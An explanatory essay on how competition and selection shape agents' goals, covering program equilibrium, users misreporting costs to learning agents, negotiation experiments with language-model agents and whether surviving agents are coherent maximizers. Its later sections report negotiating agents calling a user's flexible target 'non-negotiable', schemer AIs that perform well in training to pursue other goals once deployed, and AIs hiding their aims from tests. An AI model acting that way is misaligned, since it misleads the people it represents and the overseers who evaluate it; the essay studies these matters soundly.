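An agent that cooperated only with agents like itself would be harder to exploit. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004 and Ao and Wu discuss, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two users who submit it earn 3 each, and someone who submits anything else against it earns at most 1. Programs like this can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves, much as preferences about the opponent's preferences did in Herold and Kuzmics's model. Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space would turn two cooperators into defectors. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) work out when programs that simulate each other can support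 similar cooperation without exact matching. Visibility is a design choice here, as it never was for human faces, because a developer can publish an agent's code. The other side still has to know that the agent runs the published code. The Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between agents, requires each agent to provide a card listing details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify how the agent will behave.

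### Misreporting your goal to your own agent

Many users can't rewrite their agent, but they can choose what to tell it. For example, an advertiser enters its budget and its value per click on a website, and a program bids on its behalf in thousands of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether users should tell such programs the truth.

The programs are regret-minimizing learners, which keep adjusting until they have earned about as much as the best single action would have earned against what the others did. Such a program responds well to its rivals' actions but doesn't account for how its own behavior changes them, so giving it honest instructions may not be best for its user.

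One of their examples is a market with two firms. Suppose the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units the firms produce, and each unit costs either firm $60 to make. Each owner reports a cost to its own program, and the programs then choose output round after round until their average play settles at the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

If both owners report a cost of 60, each program produces 20 units and each firm earns $400. If one owner instead reports 45, his program produces 30 units, the rival's program learns to cut back to 15, and he earns $450 while the rival earns $225. If the rival's program had kept producing 20, his extra output would have reduced his profit to $300. The direct effect of his lie is therefore a loss of $100, and the indirect effect, through the rival's cutback, is a gain of $150.

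The rival's owner can lie too. In equilibrium, both owners report a cost of 48. Each program then produces 24 units and each firm earns $288, less than the $400 each would have earned if both had been honest. An owner who went back to the truth while the other kept lying would earn only $256.

This is the earlier duopoly with an understated cost in place of optimism. With a = 60 and b = 1, the formula for the bias that survives selection gives 12, which is the gap between the true cost and the reported one. The owners therefore arrive by calculation at the same bias that selection produces among the optimists.

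The rival's program adjusts only to output, since it has no access to the false report, just as the realist responds to an optimist's last action. The optimist risked discovering his mistake, but a program that gets all its information about costs from its owner cannot detect the owner's lie.

Lying has different consequences in other games. Kolumbus and Nisan describe one in which the first user has an action that is best whatever the second user does, and earns 2 if both are honest. By misreporting his payoffs, the first user can get his program to play his other action half the time, and the second user's program then responds in a way that suits him better. If the second user misreports too, the first user's program can end up playing the other action nearly all the time. Their payoffs then approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had been honest. In a game like matching pennies,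 where one player wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, either user can gain by lying alone. But if both lie as much as is worthwhile, they earn the same as they would have by being honest.

Honesty remains an equilibrium in the two-firm market only if one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if both have zero costs and so can't claim lower ones. In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that these programs reverse a textbook result. When the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding for herself does best to bid her true value, but a user whose program learns to bid can gain by misreporting that value to it. When the winner pays her own bid, a person does best to bid below her true value, but a user does best to tell her program the truth.

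Choosing agents can leave everyone worse off even when nobody gives an agent a distorted goal. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives a stylized example in which two parties to a contract choose AI models to bargain for them. Both settle on cheap models, and one adds a tool that looks up market prices. Each gets a payoff of 3.90, but with better models and no tool they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

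A false report can also be useful because the agent is doing its job badly. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, had 25 commercial language models bid for a client against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The winner paid its own bid, so a client who valued the item at 200 would do best by bidding 100. Dube then applied a cap that turned a bid of 100 into 64, which lowered the client's expected gain from 33 to 29. With every model, clients could recover most of the loss by exaggerating how much they valued the item. The rival's bid did not depend on the report, so the exaggeration had no indirect effect and only offset the cap.

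### Learners that care about fairness

A user might also choose what her program tries to achieve as it learns. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish learners with learners that weigh fairness and efficiency.

In their basic game, two players meet for many rounds, and in each round each player can cooperate by giving up 1 so that the other gets 2. A player's strategy specifies how likely it is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round. From time to time, a learner tries a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change if it raises its own payoff. A fair learner mostly looks for changes that raise the pair's total payoff when the two are earning about the same, and for changes that narrow the gap when one is well ahead.

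Two selfish learners that started with random strategies ended up cooperating in about 6 percent of simulations, and in most of the others both defected. When a selfish learner was paired with a fair learner instead, most pairs ended up cooperating.

To see why, suppose both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. At first this only lowers its own payoff. But the fair learner can also become more likely to cooperate after the other player has done so. Once that tendency is strong enough, the selfish learner earns the most by cooperating, so it starts to cooperate as well.

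The fair learner can find more complicated arrangements too. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, but a lone defector gets 9 and the cooperator loses 1, the players do best by taking turns defecting, which earns each 4 on average. Two selfish learners typically fail to cooperate, whereas a fair learner and a selfish one usually learn to take turns. The fair rule works less well in the stag hunt. If both players hunt hare, neither can raise the total by switching alone, so even two fair learners can get stuck hunting hare.

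McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. In the basic game, a population of selfish learners earns little because they mostly defect against each other. A rare fair learner gets most of them to cooperate and earns close to 1 per round, so it can invade. The researchers found that selfish learning is unstable in many classical games, provided that learning rules change more slowly than strategies do. If both change at a similar pace, selection favors selfish learners, perhaps because the fair learner needs time to recover its early losses.

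The fair learner's advantage comes from repeated meetings, in which it can make its cooperation depend on what the other has just done, and it doesn't require anyone to recognize the learner as fair. A user who expects many dealings with the same selfish program could earn more with an agent that cares about the two sides' total payoff and the gap between their payoffs, even if she cares only about her own money. The model provides no reason to choose such an agent for a single meeting with a stranger.

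### Experiments with language-model agents

Companies now offer AI agents that negotiate and shop for people, and several research groups have tested them. Most of these experiments vary an agent's manner, such as how tough or friendly it is, and measure the deals it gets. None of them shows a user earning more because the agent had a distorted goal.

The most realistic experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, copies of the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded real belongings for them without further human involvement. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. One wrote, "When buying — negotiate hard and lowball at first."

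These instructions made little difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that gap came from the higher asking prices those sellers had set in their interviews. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Participants chose their own instructions, so this wasn't a randomized comparison. The study could also easily have missed an effect of about a dollar, in a market where the median price was $12.

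Anthropic randomized which model people got in two of its four parallel markets. A stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than a weaker one, and paid $2.45 less when buying. In this market, users had more to gain from an agent that bargained well than from one that bargained aggressively.

Instructions mattered more in *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Outcomes varied systematically with who wrote the instructions, and the writers' personality traits shaped how the agents behaved. This suggests that users can pass their temperament to an agent without intending to, but it does not suggest that any particular temperament is an advantage.

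Toughness had mixed results in two other studies. In a large competition between negotiating agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) scored each entrant's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents tended to succeed. Dominant ones claimed more of the value when they reached an agreement, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), researchers told agents to act out emotions. Angry buyers got larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers got the smallest concessions and made the most deals. An angry agent runs the same risk as the vengeful responder in the ultimatum game, who gets nothing when her threat fails.

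*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,200 negotiations between agents, which sometimes used Schelling's own tactic. An agent described a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 percent of negotiations when it could consult a simulated user, and in 3 percent when it had only written instructions. In one case, the user had called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum," and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable." This bluffing was almost unrelated to how much the user earned (a correlation of 0.08). Agents that made more extreme opening offers tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.39), but an agent can make an ambitious first offer while wanting exactly what the user wants.

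Unlike the bet that Schelling's buyer made, this bluff is not binding. An agent can type "non-negotiable" whatever its instructions are, so the other agent has no reason to believe it. A better test of the theory would fix an agent's goal in advance, prove that goal to the other side, and compare the user's earnings with what she would earn through an agent that shared her own goal. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose varying agents' warmth and dominance in small steps and pairing every combination with every other. They consider it an open question which combination earns the most.

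Even if a distorted agent earned more, users would have to notice this before they could select it. In Anthropic's experiment, 28 people had the stronger model in one of the mixed markets and the weaker model in the other. When they compared what they had bought and sold in each, without knowing which model had acted for them, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

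## Whether the survivors are still coherent maximizers

Many of the agents that survive in these models pursue something other than their own material payoff. Calling them irrational for that reason conflates three different faults. An agent can have a goal that differs from its own success, as the spiteful fisher does. It can believe something false, as the optimist does. Or it can be incoherent, meaning that no single utility function fits its choices.

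Someone who prefers fish to rice, rice to bread and bread to fish is incoherent. If he starts with bread, he will pay a little to swap it for rice, then pay again to swap the rice for fish, and again to swap the fish for bread. He ends up with bread again and less money. When choices involve chance, economists usually also require a coherent agent to act as though it gave each outcome a number, weighted the numbers by its own probabilities, and picked the option with the highest total. They call this maximizing expected utility.

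The spiteful fisher passes both tests, even though his goal is distorted. He scores every outcome by his own earnings minus a fixed fraction of his neighbor's and picks the effort with the highest score, so his preferences cannot form a cycle.

### False beliefs that fit together

False beliefs don't make an agent incoherent either. A bettor who thinks a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent, will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and up to 20 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Someone who sells him both tickets takes in at most $1 and pays out $1, so she can't be sure of a profit. She can make an average of 20 cents on each heads ticket, but only because he is wrong about the coin. If he would pay 80 cents for heads and 30 cents for tails, she could sell him both and gain 10 cents however the coin landed, and his beliefs would be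 incoherent.

Kyle and Wang's overconfident trader makes the same kind of harmless-looking error. Given what his rival buys, he buys the number of shares that would be optimal if his estimate of the asset's value were correct. Galeazzi and Franke point out in *Smart Representations* that, on the textbook definition, a choice can be rational even if it rests on peculiar beliefs or preferences.

It is harder to keep a false belief for years and stay coherent. The duopoly's optimist keeps earning less than he expects. If luck also affects his earnings and he was certain of his return from the start, he can coherently blame every shortfall on bad luck. But a coherent agent who initially gave the true return even a small probability would eventually learn it. Lasting optimism therefore requires either complete certainty or poor learning, and only poor learning is incoherent.

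We can't learn from most of these models whether incoherent agents would survive, because the models contain none. The modelers gave every type in the trust game, the duopoly and the trading models a consistent utility function to maximize. Even Dekel and colleagues, who allow every utility function over outcomes, assume that each agent maximizes expected utility. Their newcomer who is indifferent to everything also has a utility function, which assigns every outcome the same number. These results establish that agents pursuing a goal other than material payoff can win. Testing whether coherence itself is an advantage requires a model that includes incoherent agents.

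### Preferences outside expected utility

Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, kept Dekel and colleagues' model with visible preferences but dropped the requirement that agents maximize expected utility. His agents can rank lotteries over outcomes in almost any way, as long as the ranking covers every pair of options, contains no cycles and meets two technical conditions.

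Stable populations must still earn the efficient payoff in every meeting. In games with two actions, any efficient strategy is now also stable with some population. Every such game has an efficient strategy, so every one has a stable outcome, whereas many have none with expected-utility agents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector earns 8, the efficient strategy is to cooperate 75 percent of the time, and no expected-utility preference could protect it. An expected-utility maximizer's gain from cooperating instead of defecting changes at a constant rate as its partner cooperates more. If it is indifferent when its partner cooperates 75 percent of the time, it can't prefer to defect both when its partner cooperates more often and when its partner cooperates less often.

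Von Widekind's agent defects unless its partner cooperates exactly 75 percent of the time. Against such a partner, it is willing to cooperate with any probability up to 75 percent. A newcomer who cooperates 76 percent of the time earns 0.24, and one who always defects earns 1. A newcomer who cooperates exactly 75 percent of the time earns at most 3.25, the same as the residents.

This agent violates expected utility in how it treats randomization. When its partner cooperates 75 percent of the time, the agent is indifferent between always defecting and cooperating 75 percent of the time, but it considers always cooperating worse than either. An expected-utility maximizer who was indifferent between the first two would also have to consider always cooperating equally good, because cooperating 75 percent of the time is a mixture of always defecting and always cooperating, and mixing an option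 with a worse one lowers its expected utility.

Allowing more preferences gives newcomers more ways to invade, so stable outcomes must still be efficient. It also gives residents more ways to resist invasion, so more games have stable outcomes. The new resident types that resist invasion are fragile because they have to know a partner's exact probability of cooperating. Coherent agents also remain stable in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, where full cooperation is efficient, the expected-utility type with a guilt of exactly 2 is still stable.

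The model also has a technical condition that excludes some realistic alternatives, which is that an agent who finds two of its own strategies acceptable must find mixtures of them acceptable too. People who avoid risk by giving extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse to randomize. In some games, two such people then have no equilibrium in which both act alike, and the model requires one. Rieger (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of prospect theory preferences*, studied prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. He found that in simple two-action games, a population with such preferences can resist invasion by more rational players.

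The agents that survive in von Widekind's model depart from expected utility, but each still has a definite goal. They rank all their options without cycles, so nobody could take their money through a series of trades that exploits cyclic preferences.

### Regret across many games

Galeazzi and Franke model competition between whole methods of choosing. Their agents play thousands of different games, and selection acts on their average earnings across all the games. Some agents care about their material payoff, while others care about regret, which is the gap between what they earned and the most they could have earned given what the other player did.

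The difference matters when agents have no idea what the other will do and judge each action by its worst case. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. An agent that compares worst payoffs finds 0 for either action and picks at random. An agent that minimizes its worst regret picks B, because A could leave it 2 short of what the best reply would have earned, and B only 1 short. Two regret minimizers therefore earn 2 each, while two agents that compare worst payoffs average 0.75 each.

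Galeazzi and Franke simulated 100,000 random games with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 10. Regret minimizers averaged 6.66 and the payoff-minded agents averaged 6.49 against either type of opponent. Galeazzi and Franke also proved that regret minimizers do better than payoff-minded agents against both types whenever the payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution with at least three possible values.

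The result depends on agents having vague beliefs. If they assign a definite probability to each of the other player's actions, the two preferences lead to identical choices, because for any given action of the other player, regret subtracts the same number from all of an agent's options. A payoff maximizer who treats the other's actions as equally likely also averages 6.66. Regret minimization therefore beats maximizing the worst-case payoff, but it only ties with maximizing the expected payoff, and only when there are two actions. In games with two to ten actions, expected-payoff maximizers averaged 6.91 when playing regret minimizers, while regret minimizers averaged 6.57 when playing each other.

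Regret minimization also comes closer to real incoherence than anything else in these models. Suppose option A gives a payoff of 7 or 2, depending on what the other player does, and option B gives 3 or 5. The largest possible regret is 3 for A and 4 for B, so the agent picks A. If we add an option C that gives 0 or 9, the largest regret is 7 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so the agent switches to B. Its choice between A and B depends on an option it doesn't take, and no fixed ranking of the three can account for that. This reversal can happen only with three or more actions. Regret minimizers do as well as anyone in two-action games but fall behind expected-payoff maximizers in larger ones.

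Agents with regret preferences can still win in larger games if everyone is forced to have vague beliefs. When agents had definite beliefs 98 percent of the time and no idea the other 2 percent, a population with regret preferences was the only evolutionarily stable one, ahead of payoff-minded, altruistic and competitive types. In an earlier version of the work, *Smart Transformations* (2015), having no idea 1 percent of the time was enough in two-action games. The advantage in the 98 percent case is only about 0.002 on a payoff of 6.9, and it depends on barring agents from making a rough guess. An agent that treated all possibilities as equally likely when it had no idea would do better than both the regret and payoff-minded types.

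Regret minimizers also beat the worst-case payoff agents in solitary decisions, by 6.32 to 6.24, so their advantage doesn't come from changing anyone else's behavior. Expected-payoff maximizers did better than both, averaging 6.66. The regret preference helps by making an agent less cautious when it is unsure, much as overconfidence helped Johnson and Fowler's contestants by correcting a crude rule.

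Selection can even spread regret preferences among agents whose behavior they don't currently affect. When Galeazzi and Franke added rare random changes to preferences and beliefs in two-action games, about 69 percent of agents ended up with regret preferences, although most of the population behaved identically. Agents with regret preferences lose nothing when their beliefs become vague, while agents who care about payoffs lose a good deal.

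### When a fixed action replaces a goal

An agent might also have no goal. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton let agents that optimize a utility function compete with agents that always take the same action. Each agent can see which kind it faces, and the optimizers respond to it.

If optimizing doesn't lower an agent's payoff, neither kind drives out the other. Now suppose it lowers the payoff by a small amount. On the lake, each member of the spiteful population that selection favors puts in 4.17 and earns 15.63, minus that deduction. An agent that always puts in 4.17 earns the same from the lake without the deduction, so it spreads. Once nearly everyone has a fixed effort of 4.17, an agent fixed at 3.96 earns 15.67 and does better still. The only population that resists every newcomer is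 one in which everyone always puts in 4, the equilibrium effort of two payoff maximizers. An optimizer can earn at most 16 against it, before the deduction. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this happens however small the deduction is.

That holds for a single game. A fixed-action agent that faces many games needs a separate action for each, and learning or storing each one may lower its payoff. An optimizer can carry one goal from game to game. In the simulations, agents split their time between two games like the one on the lake, often one in which effort hurts the other player and one in which it helps. When there was no penalty for extra actions, fixed-action agents usually took over. When each distinct action lowered an agent's payoff by 0.0015, optimizers with some altruism or spite won at every mix of the two games that the researchers tried. At penalties between these two, the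 population often swung back and forth between selfish optimizers and fixed-action agents.

Payoffs in these games are around 0.2 to 0.4, so 0.0015 is less than 1 percent of what an agent earns. But it is 150 times what the simulations deducted for optimizing. DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that this ratio may look unrealistically large. They answer that an agent builds a general decision procedure only once, but has to learn a new habit for every situation and recognize when to use it. Fixed actions also won when the two games were almost the same or one of them almost never came up. The simulations used only ten agents and thirty rounds, so they are better evidence of how the trade-off works than of the exact point at which fixed actions start to win.

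A utility function that gives 1 to an effort of 4 and 0 to everything else describes the fixed-action fisher. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if the utility is defined over actions or whole histories. Calling an agent coherent therefore tells us something only if we first fix what its utility depends on, such as earnings or the neighbor's losses, and then check whether that utility predicts the agent's behavior in new situations.

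### From these models to the goals of AI systems

If four conditions hold, these models support the prediction that competition will produce AI systems that coherently pursue a goal other than their own success. The systems must face varied situations, so that a general goal works better than a list of habits. Others must be able to see the goal and respond to it. The goal must be hard to fake, and the system must be unable to drop it when unobserved. But much AI training scores a system on tasks where there may be no other party to respond to its goals, and without one, a distorted goal brings no indirect benefit. The models fit better where AI agents deal with each other repeatedly, or where customers choose delegates whose code they can inspect. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that learning agents trained together may develop altruism or spite, since training often penalizes complexity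 too.

Other premises favor AI systems with no coherent goal. If a system meets only a few kinds of situation, or if deliberation takes a lot of resources, a collection of habits can do as well as a planner. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a collection a kludge. For example, if developers score a model in only a handful of ways, one motive for each could be enough to earn the highest score. The same post also gives a reason to expect more general motives, since habits fail in new environments where a general motive still applies. This is DiGiovanni and colleagues' trade-off in another setting. Imprecision may also help by itself. AlphaGalileo's *When ‘sloppy’ decisions are actually smart* describes models by Marta Couto, Fernando Santos and Christian Hilbe in which people who choose a little less precisely sometimes do better in social situations.

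Training scores can't show which kind of system has emerged. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of AI that could all do as well as possible in training: one that wants reward or influence for itself, a schemer that performs well in order to be deployed and pursue a different long-term goal, and a kludge of motivations. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes afterwards, and that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations.

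### What an observer could measure

On the lake, an observer could tell the types apart by changing one thing at a time. Suppose she controls the neighbor's effort, and can also improve the stock of fish so that the 10 in the payoff formula becomes 12. The types that appeared earlier would respond as follows:

| Type of fisher | Neighbor puts in 4 | Neighbor stays home | Neighbor puts in 4, better stock |
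|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximizer | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Spiteful (weight of 0.2) | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.20 |
| Optimist (bias of 0.53) | 4.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Fixed effort | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The spiteful fisher behaves normally when alone, because there is nobody to hurt, but the optimist still fishes too much. The fixed-effort fisher looks exactly like a payoff maximizer until conditions change. No combination of goals and beliefs would explain an incoherent fisher's efforts.

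For AI systems, researchers have mostly measured something simpler, whether a model makes the same mistake each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each question or coding task many times, usually at least 30. They split each model's errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence."

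That share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found that it was higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was about the same in both. In one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

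Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their main experiments tested models from 2025 on tasks where they saw no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, bias, or consistent error, would come to dominate as models improve. A distorted goal that selection favors would be one such gap.

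Variance is also an imperfect sign that an agent has no goal. The fixed-effort fisher has no variance, yet he has no goal to guide him when conditions change. Von Widekind's agent varies its action on purpose, cooperating 75 percent of the time. Repeating one task shows how steady an agent's behavior is, but an observer must also change the task to find out what, if anything, the agent is aiming at.

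Some tests do target the aim directly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "honest test" in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful or unproductive behavior. A model that seeks reward accepts, even though it knows that developers will then try to remove this tendency, while one that seeks lasting influence declines so that its aim stays hidden.

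### Success-seekers that choose their own commitments

Someone who expects competition to produce agents that seek their own success can accept nearly all of this. Incoherent agents are vulnerable to exploitation, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that competition may therefore select for agents that behave as though they maximize an objective, whether or not anyone designed them to. It adds that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, already scores actions with an explicit numerical reward. An agent that understands what leads to success can also apply that understanding in situations for which nobody has given it a habit or a goal.

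Such an agent could also gain the distorted agents' advantage. The optimist gains because others expect him to fish hard, and a success-seeker can create the same expectation if it can bind itself, as Schelling's buyer did with his bet. Suppose it joins the duopoly's population of optimists. When its partner can inspect it, it binds itself to act like an optimist and earns 15.51, as they do. Otherwise it acts as a realist and earns 15.58. It never does worse than the optimists and sometimes does better, so it spreads. The basic models exclude this agent because their types can't change their goals to suit the occasion.

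The answer then depends on how the agent can bind itself. If it can quietly undo its commitment, others have no reason to believe it. If it can only bind itself by permanently rewriting its goals, it becomes a coherent agent with a goal other than success, and an observer who met it later would find a real optimist. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an extreme case, in which advanced AI systems can each divide the weight in their utility between their original goals and influencing the others. In a harsh enough competition, any system that keeps much weight on its original goals falls behind, so nearly all the weight moves to influence, unless the systems agree to compete less. The survivors would have started as success-seekers of a sort and ended up with goals selected by competition.

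The argument also assumes that the agent can work out which commitments will raise its payoff. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that exact expected-utility maximization is intractable, that it may not be worth the effort, and that rationality doesn't require it. It adds that coherence alone reveals little about which goals an advanced AI will pursue. An agent born with a useful distortion doesn't have to work out which commitments to make. The success-seeker does better only where the gain from choosing better commitments outweighs the effort of choosing them.

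A company that seeks only profit could bind itself without changing its own goal, by sending an AI agent with published code and a fixed goal to one negotiation and a different agent to the next. The other side would then negotiate with a coherent agent that doesn't seek its own success.
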